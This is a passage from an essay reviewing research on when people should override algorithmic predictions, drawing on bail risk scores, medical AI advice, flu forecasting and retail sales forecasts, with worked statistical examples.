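People supervising other systems have done worse. Lee and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova (2024) where human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. If that pattern were common, having a person review every decision would offer the least protection against the worst recommendations.

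Pathologists in a randomised trial seldom adopted a machine's errors. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12 of those, a pathologist lost accuracy by adopting the wrong prediction. That is 0.2% of all observations, mainly because the AI was rarely wrong, and 10% of the observations in which it was wrong. Students and radiologists followed planted errors at much higher rates. Specialists can therefore catch rare errors, at least when they can see the slides the machine analysed.

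In another medical trial, a chatbot prepared patients' information before they saw a specialist. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's reports and the notes of those who didn't. This suggests the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot, but it doesn't show whether they would have noticed a mistake.

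Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no evidence that judges rely too much on risk scores. They cite Stevenson and Doleac's finding that the influence of risk assessments in Virginia fell over time, whereas it would have risen if judges had grown more complacent. In a laboratory study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people who received algorithmic advice about reoffending changed their predictions in only 7% of cases.

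This is good evidence against the idea that judges treat a score as a substitute for thinking, but weaker evidence that they notice errors. The bail judges described earlier often overrode the algorithm, and most of them did worse than it did. A judge who ignored every score would show no automation bias, but would decide wrongly in every case where the score was right and the judge's own view was wrong.

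A large experiment in college admissions has the same ambiguity. Lee and colleagues worked with a selective US university on 19,545 applications in its 2022 admissions cycle. Two equally defensible models, trained on slightly different past data, each scored every applicant from 1 to 10. They gave different scores to 73% of applicants, usually by a point or two. The researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. The officers saw only one score for each applicant and did not know which model had produced it. The experiment therefore tested whether their decisions depended on which score they saw, not how experts decide when they can see how uncertain a score is.

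The choice of score had little visible effect. Showing the higher of the two raised an applicant's chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The data rule out an effect of much more than one point. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so a one-point increase would still have raised their chances by about a quarter.

The officers may have discounted small differences between scores, or they may have paid the scores little attention. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications to read first, not as a recommendation to admit or reject. There is also no agreed right answer about whom a college should admit. The result shows that experts can avoid being swayed by arbitrary differences between models, but not that they can identify a wrong score.

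### Algorithm aversion

People sometimes reject a machine because they have noticed its errors, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

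Algorithm aversion and automation bias can affect the same person. Someone may follow a machine's wrong answers without noticing the errors, then reject its right answers after discovering one mistake. Seeing an error is useful if it shows what kind of case the machine gets wrong. A radiologist who learns that a tool misreads scans from one type of scanner can distrust it on those scans. But if the error shows only that the tool is imperfect, a radiologist who trusts it less overall will reject correct advice along with incorrect.

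*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by the same three researchers, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. A limited power to override might therefore improve decisions by making people accept the machine's advice in most cases. Whether decisions improve depends on how much people's changes reduce the forecasts' accuracy.

### Which cues help?

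A cue is useful if it appears much more often with right answers than with wrong ones, and if people notice it and give it about the right weight. Confidence often doesn't meet these conditions. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* compared clinicians' diagnoses with and without an AI tool. With the tool, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when its suggestion was correct and 40% of the time when it was incorrect. They tended to feel more confident when using it, but their confidence did not match the tool's accuracy.

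A machine could give users a simple cue by declining to answer when it would otherwise guess. Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, and all their guesses on the other 30 are wrong. One model guesses on 18 of them, so about one in five of its 88 answers is wrong. The other guesses on only three, so three of its 73 answers are wrong. A user has much better reason to trust an answer from the second model.

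Explanations can help people find a flaw in a machine's reasoning, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, tested this with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. Some worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked without AI.

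GPT-4 misled radiologists most often when it gave them a list of five possible diagnoses. When its leading diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 80% of the time if it came in a list, and about 30% of the time if it came with step-by-step reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can look complete, so doctors stop considering other possibilities.

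But the reasoning did not clearly help radiologists reject wrong advice. Those who saw only a diagnosis followed it about 31% of the time when it was wrong. GPT-4 was also right more often when it gave its reasoning, in 80% of cases compared with 75% for the plain diagnosis. When the researchers looked only at cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant benefit, so much of its advantage may have come from more accurate advice.

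*AI Consilium* describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not remove the harm. It also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

Citations seem more promising because a reader can check them. But in the study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors judged that at least one source supported the model's answer for 46% of its wrong answers, compared with about 85% of its correct ones. When doctors were right at first and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no source supporting the model, but in only 8 of 23 where they saw one. These samples are small, and doctors who already found the answer convincing may have judged its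 sources more generously. A source can also support part of an answer whose conclusion is wrong.

The most useful cues come from evidence that the machine did not produce, such as the gauges in the flight simulator or the ground radar that Petrov waited for. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to supply a similar cue in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, and a rating and traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings averaged assessments by three language models from different families.

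Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, though the true effect could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial tested all the cues together, so it's unclear which of them helped. Planted errors may also have been easier for the three models to detect than natural ones. If several models learned the same mistake from similar data, they could all give a wrong recommendation a green light, and the doctor would have even less reason to question it.

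People can also create independent evidence by forming their own view before they see the machine's. If the two disagree, they know the case needs another look. But they may hold on to their first answer too firmly. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but made little difference when they saw them afterwards. The doctors in Chanda's study all answered first, and when they were wrong and the machine was right, they rejected its advice more than a third of the time.

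## Why do machine predictions fail, above all when conditions change?

People would catch more of a machine's errors if they knew when to expect them. Writing about law, Fagan and Levmore (2019) argue in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Rules, Standards, and Judicial Discretion* that machine learning loses its advantage when the future stops resembling the past.

Fagan and Levmore accept that a machine with plenty of data and a stable pattern can produce finely tuned rules with few errors. Problems start when a factor that played no part in past cases begins to affect outcomes, because a formula can't give the right weight to something absent from its data. The new factor resembles Professor Glotz's broken leg, except that it can affect thousands of cases at once. They apply the argument to bail, sentencing, and familiar rules of corporate and contract law. They expect lawmakers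 to overrule machines much as judges now overrule outdated precedents, and they prefer looser standards where measurement is difficult.

Fagan (2022), in *The Un-Modeled World*, bases the argument on two conditions for learning set out by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. There must be a pattern to find, and it must repeat in a similar enough context. In Fagan's example, if the Go champion Ke Jie changed the rules so that players could capture pieces only at the edges of the board, he would easily beat the program AlphaGo until it retrained. A Go program can retrain quickly by playing against itself, but a program used in court has to wait for data on new defendants.

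A fall in the machine's accuracy is not enough reason to override it, because the case for overriding also depends on how well people adapt to the change. Fagan concludes that perfect prediction is impossible because people keep doing things that no model contains, but this limits judges' predictions too. A judge whose experience comes from the same past as the machine's data may be just as wrong after a change.

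### Overfitting and omitted variables

Fagan and Levmore name three measurement problems that should reduce trust in a model: overfitting, omitted variables and reversal paradoxes. Ayres and Listokin (2026) write in *Legal Overfitting* that a model overfits when it includes too many explanatory variables and so predicts noise. Suppose a county tests 100 irrelevant facts about defendants, such as the number of letters in their street name, and keeps any fact whose link with missed hearings would arise by chance at most 5% of the time. About five will pass. Adding them to the county's formula for predicting missed hearings makes it fit past defendants better but predict new ones worse.

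In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves to London's daily temperatures in 2000, using random samples of 30 days. The more turns a curve could make, the better it fitted those days. But when they used the curves to predict other days, extra turns improved the predictions at first and then made them worse. The curve that predicted best could make at most three turns.

*Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) explains the usual protection, which is to train a model on part of the data and test it on the rest. This works well against noise, because an accidental pattern in one part is unlikely to recur in the other. It gives little protection against change if both parts come from the same period. A model that learns from half of a court's 2019 cases and predicts the other half well may still predict later cases poorly.

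People overfit too. Ayres and Listokin argue that because earlier decisions contain some noise, a judge or lawyer trying to reconcile them may treat irrelevant details of those cases as significant. A bail judge makes the same mistake if she distrusts defendants with out-of-state addresses because two of them once fled.

An omitted variable is a factor that affects the outcome but is missing from the model. The omission may do little harm for years if the model includes something closely correlated with the missing factor. Suppose people from one district miss 20% of their hearings, compared with 10% elsewhere, because no bus runs from there to the courthouse. A model that includes the district but not travel time will predict well. Then the city opens a bus route and the district's rate falls to 10%, but the model still predicts 20%. A judge who knows about the bus has a good reason to override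 the model until officials correct it.

### Simpson's paradox

Leaving out a variable can even reverse the apparent effect of a policy, as in Simpson's paradox. Suppose a county releases 2,000 defendants, half of them under supervision.

| Defendants | Missed court with supervision | Missed court without supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 5 of 100 (5%) | 60 of 900 (6.7%) |
| High-risk | 270 of 900 (30%) | 35 of 100 (35%) |
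| **All** | **275 of 1,000 (27.5%)** | **95 of 1,000 (9.5%)** |

Within each risk group, supervised defendants miss court less often than unsupervised ones. Yet overall they miss court almost three times as often, because 90% of them are high-risk, compared with 10% of unsupervised defendants. Officials who saw only the overall figures might abolish supervision. If supervision works as well as the figures for each group suggest, abolishing it would raise missed hearings from 370 to about 417.

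The same problem occurs with real patients. In the kidney-stone data in Wikipedia's *Simpson's paradox*, one treatment succeeded more often than another for small stones (93% against 87%) and for large ones (73% against 69%), but less often overall (78% against 83%). About three-quarters of the patients who received it had large stones, which are harder to treat.

The misleading total depends on whom the county chooses to supervise. In the next table, only that choice changes, and the four rates for low-risk and high-risk defendants stay the same.

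| Who receives supervision | Missed court with supervision | Missed court without supervision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of low-risk and 90% of high-risk defendants | 27.5% | 9.5% |
| Half of each group | 17.5% | 20.8% |
| 90% of low-risk and 10% of high-risk defendants | 7.5% | 32.2% |

A model that records supervision but not risk would predict accurately under the first policy, when a supervised defendant has a 27.5% chance of missing court. If the county then began supervising half of each group, the model would overestimate the risk of supervised defendants by 10 percentage points and underestimate everyone else's by about 11. The model was wrong about why defendants miss court, but that error didn't make its predictions less accurate until the policy changed.

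Dividing defendants by risk may not remove the problem completely. Within the high-risk group, officers might prefer to supervise people with family nearby, who would have come to court anyway. Supervision would then look more useful than it is, and researchers could detect this only by also dividing defendants by whether they have family nearby, or by running a randomised trial.

### Errors of design

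Some algorithms predict badly from the start. Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that algorithms in criminal justice have often disappointed because people built them badly, not because machine prediction is bound to fail there. They call algorithms fragile because a few poor design choices can ruin the result.

One such choice is which outcome to predict. A tool has omitted payoff bias if it predicts one outcome when the decision should depend on several. For example, a tool that predicts only rearrest has this bias when judges use it for sentencing. Designers can at least check how their tool performs on the other outcomes they have data on. Kleinberg and colleagues built their algorithm to predict missed court dates, then confirmed that it also did better than judges on rearrest and violence.

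Designers also make mistakes when outcomes are missing, which is known as the selective labels problem. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe a test that avoids guessing what jailed defendants would have done. Suppose two judges see similar groups of 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90. The strict judge releases 80, and 10 of those 80 fail. The algorithm then removes the 10 people it rates riskiest from the lenient judge's 90. If only seven of the remaining 80 fail, the algorithm has chosen better than the strict judge, and the test has used only observed outcomes.

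A third error is to design the tool without considering how people will use it. Ludwig and Mullainathan reject the common assumption that people should follow an algorithm as often as possible, because judges often have information the algorithm lacks. A poor display can make that information harder to use. If a tool recommends detention above a 20% risk and shows only the recommendation, the judge can't tell a defendant at 21% from one at 60%. One reassuring fact might justify an override for the first defendant but not the second.

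### Four kinds of change

A tool without these faults can still become inaccurate as conditions change. How far retraining helps depends on what has changed.

| What changes | Example from bail | Repair | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of cases | Police make more arrests for minor offences | Give more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones | Days or weeks, if there are enough such cases |
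| The link between facts and outcomes | Text reminders help forgetful defendants come to court | Retrain on outcomes since the change | Months or years |
| The law or the aim | A statute tells judges to consider only violent crime | Choose a new outcome or cut-off, and retrain if necessary | A day for a cut-off, but years if nobody recorded the new outcome |
| Behaviour that responds to the machine | Defendants learn that a fixed address lowers the score, and borrow one | Retrain repeatedly, or stop using the fact | Retraining may never catch up |

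When the link between facts and outcomes changes, a tool cannot learn the new link until enough new outcomes are known. Suppose a county releases 400 defendants a month, needs 2,000 new cases to retrain its tool, and must wait six months to see whether each person returns to court. It will have the data 11 months after the change. Until then, a judge who knows about the text reminders may have good reason to distrust a score based largely on old missed hearings.

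When the aim of a decision changes, people have to choose the new one. Retraining the tool on the old outcome only makes it better at predicting something that no longer determines the right decision.

Officials' responses to a machine's predictions can also distort the data used to retrain it. In the invented county, supervision reduces missed hearings among high-risk defendants from 35% to 30%. A retrained model that ignored supervision would rate these defendants as safer, and the county might then withdraw the supervision that had lowered their risk. Detention is worse because it prevents the tool from getting any new data on whether defendants would have missed their hearings. Suppose the true risk of some group falls from 40% to 15%, but judges follow the tool and detain everyone in it. The retrained tool will still put the risk at 40%. If judges override the tool and release a few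 of these defendants, for whatever reason, the outcomes could help correct the estimate.

### What happened to predictions in Chicago

Criminologists have measured how badly risk scores can be affected when the link between facts and outcomes changes. In *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) followed 1,057 people who grew up in Chicago. They trained models on those born between 1979 and 1988 to predict arrest between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied the models to people born in the mid-1990s. Arrests in the city had fallen sharply in the meantime.

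The models were accurate for the older group but greatly overestimated the younger group's risk. The simplest model, which used six familiar risk factors, overpredicted their risk by about 89%. Among younger people with a predicted 40% chance of arrest, only about 21% were arrested. If a court detained everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, this error would lead it to detain people whose real risk was about 11%.

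Lowering every prediction by the same amount would not have been enough, because the links between some risk factors and arrest had changed too. Low self-control and being male predicted arrest about as strongly in both groups, but having a single caregiver predicted it much more strongly in the younger group. Having a caregiver who was a first-generation immigrant was associated with a lower risk of arrest in the older group and a higher risk in the younger one. The overprediction persisted within each racial group and among people who had already been arrested.

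The ranking of people by risk held up better than the percentages, though not well. Given one younger person who was later arrested and one who was not, the simplest model ranked the pair correctly about 67% of the time, compared with 73% for the older group. Montana and colleagues also trained new models on the younger group itself. On average, only 53% of the people the old models placed in the riskiest quarter were also in the new models' riskiest quarter. Some of that difference may be noise, because the new models were trained on only part of a small sample.

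These people were a cross-section of the city's young residents, not defendants, and the models predicted up to seven years ahead. Bail tools predict a few months ahead and rely more on criminal records, so their errors could be smaller. But agencies often go a long time without updating such tools. Until 2020, New York City predicted missed court dates with a tool from 2003 that it had never updated. Montana and colleagues recommend updating tools more often, giving more weight to recent data, and including measures of the social forces that affect a whole generation. They add that judges may also be slow to notice the same changes.

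### Stable worlds and simple rules

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues in *Psychological AI* (2023) that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with large amounts of data. He calls this the stable-world principle. Chess is such a situation because the rules fix every possible move. Predicting human behaviour is different because nobody can list everything that might happen, and Gigerenzer argues that simple rules often do as well there as complex ones, or better.

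Gigerenzer's main example is Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu-related visits to doctors from what people typed into Google. Engineers examined 50 million search terms and chose 45 variables. The model had learned that flu peaks in winter, so it underestimated visits when swine flu arrived in the spring of 2009. The engineers raised the number of variables to about 160, and the new version overestimated visits in 100 of 108 weeks. Gigerenzer and his colleagues compared Google's model with a rule that repeats the most recent week's figure. From 2007 to 2015, the rule was off by 9% on average and Google's model by 20%.

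The comparison is a little unfair to Google, because official figures arrive a week or two late and forecasters could use Google's estimates in the meantime. *Flexible Modeling of Epidemics with an Empirical Bayes Framework* (2015) used them this way and cites evidence that they helped when combined with official data. Gigerenzer also reports a study in which no complex model beat the simple rule in forecasts one or two weeks ahead, but a neural network did best at three or four weeks.

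There is a sound statistical reason why a simple method can win. Gigerenzer and Brighton use a standard formula for the average squared error of a prediction:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a method's average prediction is from the truth, across all the samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method can predict. Suppose a group's true risk is 20%. A simple method always predicts 23%, so its squared bias is 9 and its variance is zero. A flexible method predicts 15% with half of the possible samples and 25% with the other half, so its bias is zero and its variance is 25. The simple method therefore has the smaller error. With four times as much data, the flexible method's variance would fall to about 6, and it would have the smaller error.

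Gigerenzer gives an extreme case from investing, a rule that divides money equally among all available assets. The rule uses no data, so it has no variance. In 20 comparisons that Gigerenzer and Brighton describe, giving every factor equal weight likewise predicted better on average than regression. Regression, which estimates a separate weight for each factor, fitted the original data better.

Change favours simple methods partly because it reduces the amount of relevant data. If a court has 100,000 cases from before a major reform but only 2,000 from after it, the 2,000 may be all that is relevant, and a flexible model trained on them will have high variance until more cases arrive.

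But simple rules can go out of date too. In Chicago, the model with six factors overpredicted by 89%, while one that chose from 35 factors overpredicted by 56%. The flu rule succeeded largely because it used new data every week, and a nine-factor bail score that nobody updates lacks that advantage. Gigerenzer also describes a rule that predicts missed court dates using only age and earlier missed dates. On 165,000 cases, it did as well as complex models with 64 factors and better than judges. That is a good argument for simplicity, since people can understand the rule and work it out by hand, but it doesn't show that the rule would be any more likely than the complex models to stay accurate when conditions change.

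### Can machines keep up?

One reply to Fagan, Levmore and Gigerenzer is that people can monitor and update a machine. Suppose a tool predicts that 20% of a group will miss court. If 400 people are released, about 80 should miss court, and the number will usually fall between 64 and 96 if the prediction is right. If only 50 do, something has probably changed. Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that an algorithm's faults are easier to diagnose and correct than a person's, which seems right when somebody is checking. Often nobody is, and New York went 17 years without an update. Monitoring also works poorly for groups that judges nearly always detain.

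A fixed score can't take account of a new bus route unless its designers add it to the inputs. The general-purpose language models of 2026 can read a defendant's whole file and a notice about the route, and use both without retraining. People are therefore no longer the only ones with some of the information that used to justify overrides. This is a serious objection to any argument that assumes the machine uses only a short list of old facts.

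Reading about a change doesn't show how large its effect is. Until people have taken the new bus to court, neither a language model nor a judge has outcomes that show whether the district's risk has fallen to 10% or only to 18%. The model may guess better than the judge, but a court would have to test that, and test it again whenever the supplier changes the model, because the answers may change even if nothing in the county has.

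### Are legal data sets still small?

Fagan and Levmore also suggested in 2019 that AI should not be expected to outperform people in law, because huge data sets are rare there. For bail, this was doubtful even then, because the PSA's designers had hundreds of thousands of cases and the algorithm that Kleinberg and colleagues built had already done better than judges.

Legal predictions can be limited by a shortage of relevant past cases. Computational Legal Studies, a blog on quantitative legal research, describes a model that correctly predicted 70.2% of US Supreme Court case outcomes over nearly two centuries. Over the most recent century, it beat a simple baseline by only about 5%. More computing power can't produce more past Supreme Court cases, and the justices change. A dispute over a new kind of contract clause may have no close precedent. Language models reduce this difficulty for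 reading tasks because they learn from text far beyond any one court's records, but they don't supply the missing outcomes needed to estimate how often a rare event occurs.

Even large legal data sets can be poor. Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that most reporting of US criminal justice data, including basic crime statistics, is voluntary. *New horizons in criminal legal data* (2024) finds that national surveys often ask about prison, although other contact with the criminal legal system is more common. In the bus example, even a million records would leave travel time out of the model if none of them included it.

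## Do people do better than machines when conditions change?

A machine that predicts badly after a change may still predict better than the people who use it. In the earlier worked example, overrides raised accuracy from 70% to 81% when the machine's error rate rose to 30%, but only because the person still caught 60% of the errors. Suppose the change also confuses the person, who now catches 20% of the errors and still overrides 10% of the correct answers. In 100 cases, the person corrects 6 errors and introduces 7, so accuracy falls from 70% to 69%.

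Much of the evidence on this question comes from companies that forecast sales, which soon find out how much they sold.

### New products at a car-parts retailer

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) tested overrides at a US retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer's tool used local car registrations, the weather and each product's history to choose underperforming products to remove from particular stores. The retailer's merchants, the employees who decide what the stores stock, overrode more than half of these removals. For 12 months, the retailer ignored these overrides in randomly selected stores and followed them in the rest. The trial covered more than 30,000 products, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

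The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. The overrides raised it by more than 23% for products in their growth stage, which were new to the market. But the merchants did worse than the tool on mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority.

The tool had little past data on new parts. Manufacturers see demand for these parts before independent retailers do, because drivers usually get parts from a dealership while their car is under warranty. The merchants could ask suppliers about this demand, and said in interviews that they often exchanged such information with them.

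The merchants' results may reflect a reluctance to remove products rather than skill in judging them. Every override in the trial kept a product that the tool had marked for removal, so merchants who simply disliked removing products would also have done well on those whose sales were about to grow and badly on those in decline. If that is what happened, the retailer could get the same benefit by exempting new products from the tool.

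A second experiment gives better evidence that the merchants had useful knowledge. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) report in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* that profits at a spare-parts chain were 4.92% higher when merchants could change the demand forecasts used by an inventory algorithm. For growth-stage products, the average squared forecast error was 2.35 when merchants could make changes and 5.98 when they couldn't. For established products, it was about 2.25 either way.

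Kesavan and colleagues also show when such changes reduce error. Let ε be the machine's error (its forecast minus actual demand) and η the merchant's change to the forecast. The variance of the new error is

Var(ε) + Var(η) + 2Cov(ε, η)

The merchant's changes (η) add variance of their own, so they reduce the total variance only if they offset the machine's errors (ε) strongly enough that Cov(ε, η) is below −½Var(η). In the experiment, Var(η) was about 2,361 and the covariance about −2,065, so the total variance fell by about 1,768. Raising or lowering every forecast by the same amount would not have reduced the variance.

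A person can be right about the direction of a machine's error and still make the forecast worse by correcting too much. If the forecast is 10 units too high, cutting it by 5 helps. Cutting it by 20 leaves it 10 units too low, which is just as far off, and cutting it by 30 leaves it 20 units too low.

The extra profit came almost entirely from the fifth of products with the highest total margins. For some groups of low-margin products, the merchants' changes reduced profits. The merchants may have taken more care when more money was at stake.

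### Which changes to a sales forecast help?

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, found that people were much less likely to improve a sales forecast when they raised it than when they lowered it. An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives detailed results for about 66,000 forecasts at three manufacturers and a retailer. At each company, a computer predicted sales from past figures. Staff from departments such as sales and production then met to review the forecasts, using information about promotions, weather and customers. The manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their forecasts, and the retailer changed about 10%.

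The table compares the average error before and after staff changed a forecast with the error from simply repeating the last period's sales.

| Change to the forecast | Computer's error | Error after the change | Error from repeating last period's sales | Changes in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 29.1% | 39.6% | 39.8% | 34.4% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 46.9% | 26.6% | 41.4% | 28.3% |
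| Retailer, upward | 32.1% | 64.9% | 27.6% | 50.6% |
| Retailer, downward | 40.9% | 28.5% | 24.5% | 20.5% |

The averages exaggerate the harm from upward changes. They measure each error as a percentage of actual sales, so a forecast can be at most 100% too low but can be any amount too high. The manufacturers' upward changes reduced the median error from 20.2% to 17.6%, but a minority of very bad changes did most of the damage. The retailer's upward changes were harmful by either measure, since they doubled the median error.

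Fildes and colleagues attribute much of this pattern to optimism. Staff raised forecasts too far and often lowered others too little. Changes that were in the right direction but too small consistently improved accuracy.

Larger changes were more often in the right direction. At the manufacturers, 74% of the larger upward changes went the right way, compared with 55% of the smaller ones. Fildes and colleagues suggest that people make a large change only when they have information they consider reliable, such as plans for a promotion. But the larger changes were also more biased, so people with a good reason to raise a forecast still tended to raise it too much. Forecasters would lose the least by giving up small changes based on weak information.

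The last comparison in the table matters most for a changing environment. When the manufacturers' staff lowered a forecast, their version was much more accurate than both the computer's forecast and the latest sales figures, so they probably had useful private information. The retailer's staff also improved on the computer when they lowered a forecast, but repeating last week's sales would have been more accurate still, so the retailer needed a better formula more than it needed overrides.

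### Grocery orders during the pandemic

Many people expected human judgement to do better than machines when Covid-19 disrupted shopping. In September 2020, Marketplace's *Grocers are scrambling to face another pandemic panic* quoted Rudi Leuschner, a professor of supply chain management, as saying that retailers were turning to "human intuition" because computers couldn't make sense of how people were shopping.

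Wang, Sanchez Rodrigues and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm aversion during disruptions*, tested this idea with data from a European online grocer. The grocer used an algorithm to recommend how much safety stock to hold in case forecasts were wrong. In 2020 its managers departed from these recommendations more than they had before the pandemic, usually by ordering more. Wang and colleagues simulated following the algorithm instead for 28 products. In the simulation, availability was 10.6% higher than under the managers' decisions, and 16.2% higher with a formula that reacted faster to new forecast errors.

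The managers were right that demand had become harder to predict, but a formula can measure that too. The grocer's algorithm apparently gave equal weight to each of the past 30 days. Suppose forecasts have usually been wrong by about 10 units and suddenly start being wrong by 40, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. After three days, such an algorithm would estimate the typical error at only about 16 units, while a formula that gives half the weight to the latest day would estimate it at about 38.

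The simulation is limited because Wang and colleagues had to infer which algorithm the grocer used, assumed that suppliers would have delivered the same share of any order regardless of its size, and studied only one distribution centre. Still, average stock levels would not have differed significantly under the algorithms, which suggests that the managers' main problem was holding stock at the wrong times rather than holding too little.

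### Replacing a formula with a fresher one

Google Flu Trends, which was based on searches, did worse than repeating the latest official figure. This also shows that a formula may need to be replaced with another formula. Officials sometimes revise their figures later, so in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) also ran the comparison with the figures first published. Repeating the latest figure still had a lower average error, at 0.27 percentage points against 0.42 for Google Flu Trends.

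Not every simple rule predicted flu well. When Katsikopoulos and colleagues tried repeating the figure from a year earlier, the forecasts missed the swine flu outbreak and had an average error of 0.73 points. Repeating the latest figure gave an error of 0.20 points on the same revised data. The first two versions of Google Flu Trends became less accurate as they aged. News about flu may also have led healthy people to search for it, which would have made searches a less reliable sign of illness.

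Google's data were still useful in a model that adapted to such changes. Tobias Preis and Suzy Moat built one that allowed for rises in searches without a matching rise in reported flu. According to Warwick Business School's *New more accurate nowcast using Google Flu Trends*, its errors were up to 52.7% smaller than those of a model that used official data alone.

These improvements came from changes to the tools and didn't require anyone to correct the estimates week by week. Such changes work well if new outcomes arrive quickly. A person has more to add when the relevant outcomes don't exist yet. For example, a planner who has seen the advertising schedule can anticipate a promotion starting on Monday that a rule repeating last week's sales would miss.

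### How quickly people notice a change

Some experiments change a machine's accuracy partway through to see how people react. In one, described by Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) in *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions*, 100 people each solved 30 chess puzzles. For each puzzle, they chose a move, saw an AI's suggestion, made a final choice and then got feedback. For one group, the share of good suggestions fell from 80% to 20% after puzzle 20.

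These players were slow to adapt. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed the data and found that 70% of their final moves were good in the ten puzzles before the change, 21% in the next five, and 33% in the last five. The players' first choices did not worsen to a similar degree, so the puzzles had not suddenly become harder.

The players had enough evidence to react sooner. If an AI is right 80% of the time, the chance that at least four of five suggestions are bad is less than 1%, and most players would have seen that many bad suggestions within five puzzles of the change. They may have kept following the AI partly because they blamed themselves. Chong reports in *Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* that the AI's poor performance lowered people's confidence in themselves, which affected whether they accepted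 its suggestions.

People can also distrust a machine for too long. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), participants bet on whether an AI's answers were right. After a few confident but wrong answers, they bet less and became worse at judging which answers were correct. Their judgement began to improve again only about 25 examples later. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), when following the AI made someone's answer worse on one task, that person trusted it less on the next and made a larger error.

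Steady improvement in a machine doesn't always restore trust. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) describes an experiment in which a system became more accurate for some participants and less accurate for others. Most of the experienced participants who saw it get worse rightly said they had come to trust it less, but so did five people whose system had become more accurate. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which users often made the reverse mistake and kept trusting a system after a supplier's update had made it worse.

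### Why experience teaches slowly

One person usually sees too few cases to tell a change from bad luck. Suppose a machine's error rate has been 10%, and a manager finds four errors in the latest 20 cases. The rate may have doubled, but even at 10%, the machine would make at least four errors in 20 cases about 13% of the time. If ten managers combine their records and find 40 errors in 200 cases, chance is no longer a plausible explanation. An organisation that combines its records can therefore detect a change long before any one employee reliably could.

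People also see changes that aren't there. Fildes and colleagues cite experiments in which forecasters saw false patterns in random variation and adjusted forecasts without new information. In one, by Lim and O'Connor, people kept making adjustments even though a display showed that these were reducing accuracy and costing them money. Fildes and Goodwin, who studied about 147,000 forecasts, note that a large error in the previous forecast can prompt people to adjust the next one. One error is weak evidence that conditions have changed, just as one shocking crime gave the bail judges described earlier almost no information about the next defendant.

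Feedback would help only if it showed what the machine would have achieved without the override. When a store removes a product, its merchants never see what that product would have sold there. The car-parts retailer could compare the two decisions because it had ignored the overrides in randomly chosen stores. Most organisations have no such comparison, and some don't know how much they override. *Stability and innovation in the use of forecasting systems* (2020) followed a pharmaceutical company for 15 years. At the start, its managers believed they used their forecasting system extensively, but most of the company's forecasts were manual overrides.

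An override made out of habit can also look like a judgement about a new situation. In 2010, the fashion retailer Zara introduced a tool that recommended prices for clearance sales, after a version of it raised revenue by almost 6% in a pilot. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, found that managers kept using an older rule of thumb that focused on how long the stock would last. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each extra week needed to sell the stock raised the probability of an override by 2.3%. The tool already took stock into account, so these managers were mostly applying their old rule.

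### Signs of real change

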